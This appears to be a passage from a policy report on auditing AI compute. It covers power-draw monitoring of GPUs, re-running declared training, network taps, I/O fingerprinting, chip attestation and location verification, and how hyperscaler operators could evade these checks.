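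An auditor can also look for anything that differs from the declared work, without knowing what forbidden work looks like. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the supply current of an H200 while it was idle and while it ran permitted inference, then fitted a statistical model to those recordings. In the test, the model detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, each lasting from about 5 seconds to 4 minutes. Half of the alarms came within 3 seconds, and the model raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

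This approach depends on good reference recordings. When Kimpson left idle time out of the reference, the monitor raised an alarm during 99.97% of idle time, so an auditor would quickly notice the mistake. But when the reference included some training, the monitor could miss hidden training without raising extra alarms. The auditor therefore has to supervise the recordings and regularly test the monitor with work that should set it off. Recordings from a single session aren't enough, because with a short reference from one day, the monitor flagged 29% of the same permitted work on other days.

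Kimpson's test used one small model on one chip. A cloud company runs thousands of customers' programs, and the auditor would need a reference for every permitted type of work. The method would suit a site that serves a few known models much better than one that rents chips to the public.

### What is known about TPUs and Trainium

These power experiments all used Nvidia hardware, and Gargiulo and Kulp say they haven't established whether their results apply to other devices. Public figures for in-house chips mostly give the chips' power level, but not how it changes from moment to moment.

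The once-a-second rhythm should exist on TPUs and Trainium too, because it comes from how developers organize training. If thousands of chips calculate together and then wait for each other's results, their combined power use should rise and fall. The size and speed of these swings could differ. A system with very fast links might spend less time exchanging data, or exchange it during the next calculation, which would make the dips shallower.

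The results from individual chips are less likely to apply unchanged to Google's and Amazon's chips. The dip during a model update depends on the chip's memory and power supply, and both companies design their own boards. An auditor would have to find a suitable place for the probe on each board and make new recordings for each chip generation. Google and Amazon could help by letting researchers measure a few racks while they run known workloads.

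### Checking that declared work really ran

If a company may train some models but not others, the auditor has to check that the declared jobs ran as described and that the chips did nothing else. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of evidence for this. One uses security features in the chips. Two use devices outside the chips: network taps, which copy the data that chips exchange, and analog sensors, such as power meters, combined with re-running some of the declared work. The other three are the whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work that could also reveal hidden sites. Each layer could in principle verify compliance without the others, but Baker and colleagues expect that operators could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on them.

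To re-run training, the auditor uses checkpoints, copies of the model that the company saves during training. The auditor picks two consecutive checkpoints at random, loads the earlier one on a trusted cluster, repeats the declared steps with the declared data, and compares the result with the later one. For inference, the auditor can pick random requests and check whether the declared model gives the recorded answers.

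Re-running recorded computation tests whether it took place. If a re-run always exposes a false record, the auditor needs the same sample sizes as for checking chips. But a company might produce records that pass the check without having done the declared training. Researchers have proposed further tests, such as requiring a random starting point and checking whether the model has memorized the data it has just processed, but nobody has shown that these rule out every false record.

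The trusted cluster would ideally use the same type of chip as the operator, because different hardware can give slightly different results. In-house accelerators are much harder for an auditor to get independently. An auditor can buy Nvidia chips from many sellers, but must get TPUs from Google or one of its partners. As Google and Amazon start to sell their chips to others, an auditor may be able to get some through a customer. Microsoft and Meta have not announced similar sales of Maia or MTIA.

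An auditor who uses the operator's chips must also trust hardware that the operator designed. Baker and colleagues suggest that the operator could convert its code to run on the auditor's own hardware as a cross-check. The auditor could also simulate the chip in software, but one expert told Baker and colleagues that this takes about 10,000 times as much computing, so it would be practical only for very small samples.

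The operator also needs assurance that the auditor won't steal its models. Baker and colleagues propose that the auditor supply and run the cluster while the operator controls what information leaves the room. Nobody has yet built such a cluster for AI verification.

### How much work electricity readings could miss

Even if every job on its list is genuine, the company may have left others out. To find them, the auditor can estimate the total computation from the electricity readings and subtract what the declared jobs used. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting.

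The difficulty is that operations don't all use the same amount of energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured between 0.79 and 19.5 trillionths of a joule per operation on Nvidia A100s, a factor of about 25. Most of the difference came from the number format, since 8-bit arithmetic takes much less energy than 32-bit. Even within one 16-bit format, the energy per operation varied by a factor of two depending on the data.

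The auditor therefore has to accept any reading that the declared work could plausibly explain. If that work could have used as little as E₁ or as much as E₂, including the chip's overhead, the energy readings allow for:

largest hidden computation = (E₂ − E₁) ÷ energy per hidden operation

Hidden work must also fit into the time that declared work leaves free. The table shows the resulting upper limits on hidden work as a share of the chip's full capacity. Each row keeps the conditions of the rows above it.

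| Condition | Most hidden work the readings could miss |
|---|---|
| The auditor knows the power draw and the declared number format | 1.16 |
| The auditor re-runs the declared work at a known clock speed | 0.34 |
| Hidden work uses as much energy per operation as two language-model workloads that the team measured | 0.071 |
| The chip's overhead is that of a working chip, not a cold one | 0.059 |

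The first limit is above 1 because the chip can perform more operations in some formats than in the declared one. The limit is cautious because it combines the worst cases, and a real operator may not be able to reach it. In a test, though, hidden work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity went undetected. Power readings are therefore weak evidence of how much a chip has computed.

Re-running helps only if the auditor knows the clock speed, because a chip's energy use per operation varies with its speed. Otherwise, the limit stays at about 1. Kimpson and colleagues know of no deployable way to get the clock speed. The third condition is an assumption, about what the operator is hiding, that an auditor might not be able to justify.

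Even at the lowest limit, 0.059, an auditor of a hyperscaler with a million chips, each as powerful as an H100, could miss the work of 59,000 of them, almost six times the largest cluster that *A Narrow Path* would allow. This is only an illustration, since Kimpson and colleagues haven't worked out a limit for a whole facility. They tested individual A100s and used the chips' built-in power readings instead of an external meter.

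### Network taps

An auditor can learn much more about a job from its data traffic than from its electricity use. When chips train a model together, they exchange pieces of the model and intermediate results. Baker and colleagues propose taps that record random samples of this traffic, so that the auditor can check whether the samples match the declared program.

The links between individual chips are the best place for a tap, but also the hardest to reach. They carry terabytes a second and often use proprietary designs, so manufacturers would have to redesign the hardware around the chips. For a TPU superpod, the auditor would probably also need Google to explain how its links work. Taps between servers or racks would be easier to install, but would miss whatever the chips exchange within a server or rack. Traffic between servers or racks can still reach about 100 gigabytes a second, enough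 to fill a one-terabyte drive in 10 seconds.

If the operator encrypts the traffic, it also has to share the keys securely. Analysis of the recorded traffic is the least developed part. Baker and colleagues list proving from that traffic that a cluster ran the declared program and nothing else as an unsolved problem. For now, they see the simpler taps as a supplement to checking work by re-running it.

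### Fingerprinting the data that enters and leaves

An auditor could monitor only the cables that connect the cluster to the outside world, rather than the links between chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a device that would compute a hash of all the data passing through those cables. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data, and nobody can practically reconstruct the data from it.

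The auditor would receive only the fingerprints, while the operator kept the data. Later, the auditor would choose some fingerprints at random, and the operator would have to provide the matching data in a secure facility. The facility would re-run the declared computation to check that it produced the recorded output. Optical splitters would give each side a copy of the signals, so both could check the device without having to trust the same processor.

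The device works with any chip because it sits outside the cluster, so Google wouldn't have to modify its TPUs. The re-running step would still need suitable hardware. The operator would also have to store all the traffic, including customers' requests, for as long as the agreement required. Customers that encrypt their own data might have to cooperate too.

A successful check would show that the data leaving the cluster came from declared work. Other work could still take place inside, but its results would be hard to get out. Some information could also be hidden in the AI output itself, because the output varies slightly between runs. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that up to about 40 megabits a second could escape this way from a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, enough to move a one-terabyte model out in less than three days. Software that makes a model give exactly the same answer each time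 would reduce the amount that could escape, and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek has released such software for one of its models.

The proposal is still a design. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, far less than the 100 gigabits a second that a typical link at the edge of a data center carries. However, companies already use hardware that can process traffic at the higher speed. The scheme also assumes that the monitored cables are the only way out of the cluster, so inspectors would have to make sure the site had no hidden cables or transmitters.

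## What would chip-level attestation add?

In an off-chip audit, inspectors check a sample of chips every few months and rely on seals, cameras and meters in between. If each chip could send the auditor signed reports over a network, a computer could do much of this work every day.

| Task | Off-chip audit | Audit with signed reports |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm that listed chips exist | Inspectors read labels on a sample | A server queries every working chip |
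| Notice moves between visits | Seals, cameras and short-notice visits | Frequent location checks |
| Record how chips are used | Job logs, power readings and re-run work | Signed logs or counters on each chip |

### Checking a chip's identity

A signed identity check relies on a pair of linked numbers called keys. The chip uses its private key to sign messages. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but can't produce one. The check has four steps:

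1. During manufacture, the chip generates its private key, and the manufacturer enters the public key in a register.
2. The auditor sends the chip a random number that nobody has used before.
3. The chip signs the number, along with a fingerprint of its firmware, and sends both back.
4. The auditor checks the signature against the register.

The random number stops the operator from resending an old reply. Modern GPUs can already attest to their configuration and state in this way, according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*.

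Attestation checks could replace most repeat counts. Inspectors need about 20 minutes to check a chip by hand, but a server handling 1,000 replies a second would check a million chips in about 17 minutes. It would also check every chip instead of a sample. Without attestation, a company's auditor would need about 570 inspectors to notice that 16 chips out of a million were missing. A private key is also much harder to copy than a printed label.

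### Checking its location

A signature doesn't show where the chip is, but the time the reply takes can limit how far away it could be. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometers in a millisecond. The auditor sends the random number from a server at a known place, times the signed reply, and calculates:

maximum distance = signal speed × (round-trip time − signing time) ÷ 2

If the reply takes 3 milliseconds and the chip needs 1 millisecond to sign it, the chip is at most 200 kilometers away. With servers in several cities, the auditor can narrow the area further, because the chip must be within range of all of them. A cautious auditor would use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometers per millisecond, in case the operator has a faster link than fibre.

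An operator can delay a reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but can't send a valid one before the random number arrives. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, therefore describes this method as harder to fake than GPS, though much less precise. Ordinary network delays reduce the precision. In *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location*, test signals sent from the same part of British Columbia got replies several times faster from Amazon's cloud than from Microsoft's.

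The signing time is another weakness for an in-house chip, because the auditor may have to get it from the company that designed the chip. If the company claimed 5 milliseconds when the chip needed only 1, the chip could be 400 kilometers farther away than the formula allowed. The auditor could time a reference chip in a laboratory, or assume that signing takes no time and accept a larger search area.

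Daily checks would quickly reveal that an operator had moved chips from Iowa to Finland. The auditor could also query every site at the same moment, which would stop an operator from moving chips between sites ahead of inspectors. Without signed reports, the auditor would have to prevent this by watching the loading docks at every site or visiting several sites at once.

### How CSET compared the methods

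In October 2026, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University published a study of ways to find smuggled AI chips. Jacob Feldgoise, a co-author, discussed the results with Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?* The study compared physical, mail-in and video inspections, as well as inventory software and geolocation. It judged whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

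Only physical inspections and delay-based checks met all four criteria. All the others fell short on security, including mail-in inspections, which resemble the random return requests that Avellar and Grunewald recommend.

The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions, and physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than delay-based checks. CSET still concluded that the best system would probably add a small number of physical inspections to the delay-based checks. *Location Verification for AI Chips* had earlier estimated that a delay-based system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run.

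CSET says delay-based checks are accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometers) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A signal travels that distance through fibre and back in about a third of a millisecond, so even a small extra delay can distort the result. The checks can't reliably tell nearby data centers apart or show who is using a chip remotely.

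An accuracy of 20 miles is usually enough to show which country a chip is in, but not which building, so a hyperscaler could move racks from a declared hall to a rented one across town and still pass the check. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes a possible remedy in which chips regularly check which other chips are near them. If someone moved one chip, its neighbors would no longer match.

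CSET's cost result may not apply to in-house chips either. Smugglers can scatter chips among many buyers, but a hyperscaler keeps most of its chips in large data centers, where inspectors can check many in one trip.

### Nvidia's software and site visits

Nvidia already has software for checking chips remotely. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers monitor chips across their data centers, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tool is free and open-source and uses cryptography to check that GPUs are intact. It estimates a GPU's location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

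On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require non-American "neoclouds", companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, to use the tool. Nvidia said it covered more than 100,000 data center GPUs. That is about 1.4% of the 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips Nvidia had shipped by October 2025, and it has sold many more since.

Older chips are harder to include. Fleet Intelligence's attestation works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, according to Voltgrid News, so it leaves out the 4 million Hoppers. For location checks, however, AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reported in 2025 that existing chips would need only a firmware update.

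Nvidia also said it would continue to verify chips at customers' sites after delivery, so even the company that designed the chips and wrote the software doesn't rely on the software alone.

Nvidia's requirement doesn't apply to Google, Amazon, Microsoft or Meta, which are American. Congress is considering a broader rule, the Chip Security Act, which would require companies to verify the location of advanced chips. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the act's aim as keeping American chips out of unauthorized regions, so it is not designed to audit accelerators that hyperscalers keep in the United States.

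An industry group that includes Nvidia called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America. Nvidia didn't respond to requests to confirm his account.

### Better records of use

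Attestation could also show what chips do in much more detail than a power meter can. Baker and colleagues describe chips that log traces of their own activity for confidential analysis. Two existing features would support this. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved firmware, and confidential computing isolates a program and its data from the rest of the machine. Baker and colleagues think on-chip methods could eventually have the smallest margins of error of any technical approach. But they have not worked out how to verify what a program does if its author has disguised it, even when the firmware is trustworthy.

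*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* criticizes policy researchers for proposing such features without asking whether engineers can build them. It rates 20 mechanisms for feasibility and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature. For example, it judges that on-chip metering, which would count a chip's operations, still needs research.

The paper compares three designs for a meter. The cheapest would use performance counters that chips such as the H100 already have. The paper describes this as the weakest option against a cheating operator, because firmware can access the counters and engineers designed them for debugging. The second would spread 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each of which would have to authorize continued use. On an H100, they would take up less than 1% of the area. The third would put a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure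 to monitor all instructions and data entering or leaving the AI chip. Nobody has published how much this would slow the chip down.

The paper cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and another four years to deploy them widely. If they started in January 2027, they would finish between mid-2032 and early 2035. By then, chip production may have spread to more companies and countries, which would make it harder to get the mechanisms into every chip.

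The paper also argues that treaties need hardware that shows signs of tampering, but it doesn't have to be tamper-proof. Nuclear inspectors work to a similar standard, since anyone can cut a seal but the inspectors will see that it is broken.

### When the operator holds the keys

A hyperscaler could add attestation features to its own accelerators without having to persuade customers to buy them, but it would then be designing the system used to audit it.

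When a cloud company installs Nvidia chips, Nvidia designs the attestation system and the cloud company runs the chips. A signed report is therefore evidence about the cloud company from a system that another company designed. For an in-house accelerator, the same company designs the chip, writes its firmware, runs the data center and would normally control the signing keys, so the chip's signed reports are no more independent than the company's own inventory records.

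Suppose a hyperscaler secretly moves 10,000 accelerators to an undeclared site but keeps copies of their private keys. It could leave an ordinary server in the declared hall to sign replies for the missing chips. The identity checks would succeed because the keys are genuine, and the location checks because the server is in the right place. If the company controls the firmware, it could also make working chips undercount their operations.

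Self-signed reports would still help against honest mistakes by revealing outdated inventory entries. They might also deter a company that interprets rules in its own favor, since forging signatures would clearly be fraud. They would offer almost no protection against an operator willing to forge them.

Treaty partners could have the same problem with Nvidia's chips. Baker and colleagues list "untrusted suppliers" as a severe security challenge for on-chip verification. A Chinese inspector, for example, might not trust keys controlled by an American company.

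### How outsiders could make the reports trustworthy

One solution is for outsiders to vet the hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* mentions OpenTitan and Caliptra, two open-source designs for the part of a chip that protects its keys and checks its firmware. Anyone can review an open design, so the auditor wouldn't have to rely on the company's description of it.

The auditor would also have to confirm that the foundry had built the approved design. Baker and colleagues suggest scanning the layout of finished chips and comparing it with the design files, but list this comparison as an open research problem. Existing accelerators without secure hardware might need replacing, which for Amazon could mean more than 1.4 million Trainium2 chips.

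Giving a third party control of the keys would deal with the forged replies. Each chip could generate a private key internally that the operator would never see, and a regulator or international body could certify the matching public key before the operator received the chip. This would require secure equipment at the factory and a chip that can't be made to reveal its key or sign false statements for the operator, so the hardware would still need vetting.

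A determined operator might still extract the keys, since it has years of physical access to its own chips. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that such access may make this possible. They propose identifying GPUs by their hardware characteristics instead, and correctly re-identified up to 100% of them in small tests. The error rate would have to be extremely low for a large fleet, because misidentifying one chip in 10,000 would mean 100 mistakes in a fleet of a million.

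A company that controls the register of chip keys could invent keys for chips that don't exist. Registering chips at the factory would solve this problem. The packager could power up each chip during its final test and send the public key directly to the auditor, who would need cooperation from TSMC and any other packager, such as Intel. *Location Verification for AI Chips* similarly recommends combining location checks with a central chip registry. With factory registration, the auditor would know how many chips to expect, but a registered chip could still send false reports.

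An auditor facing a dishonest operator would need vetted hardware, independently certified keys and chips registered at the factory. Registration could start soonest, because packaging companies already test and record finished chips.

### Chips that send nothing

Attestation can't reveal a chip that never reports. A company can keep its undeclared chips off any network the auditor can reach, and its declared chips will still pass every check.

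With a complete factory register, the auditor would know how many chips had not responded. But many chips would not respond for legitimate reasons. A broken chip may be unable to sign anything, and hundreds of thousands of delivered TPUs may still be waiting for installation. An operator could claim that its hidden chips were among those awaiting installation, so the auditor would have to send someone to count the uninstalled chips.

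Like other production records, the register would omit chips made before it began and chips from factories outside the agreement, so the auditor wouldn't know that replies from those chips were missing.
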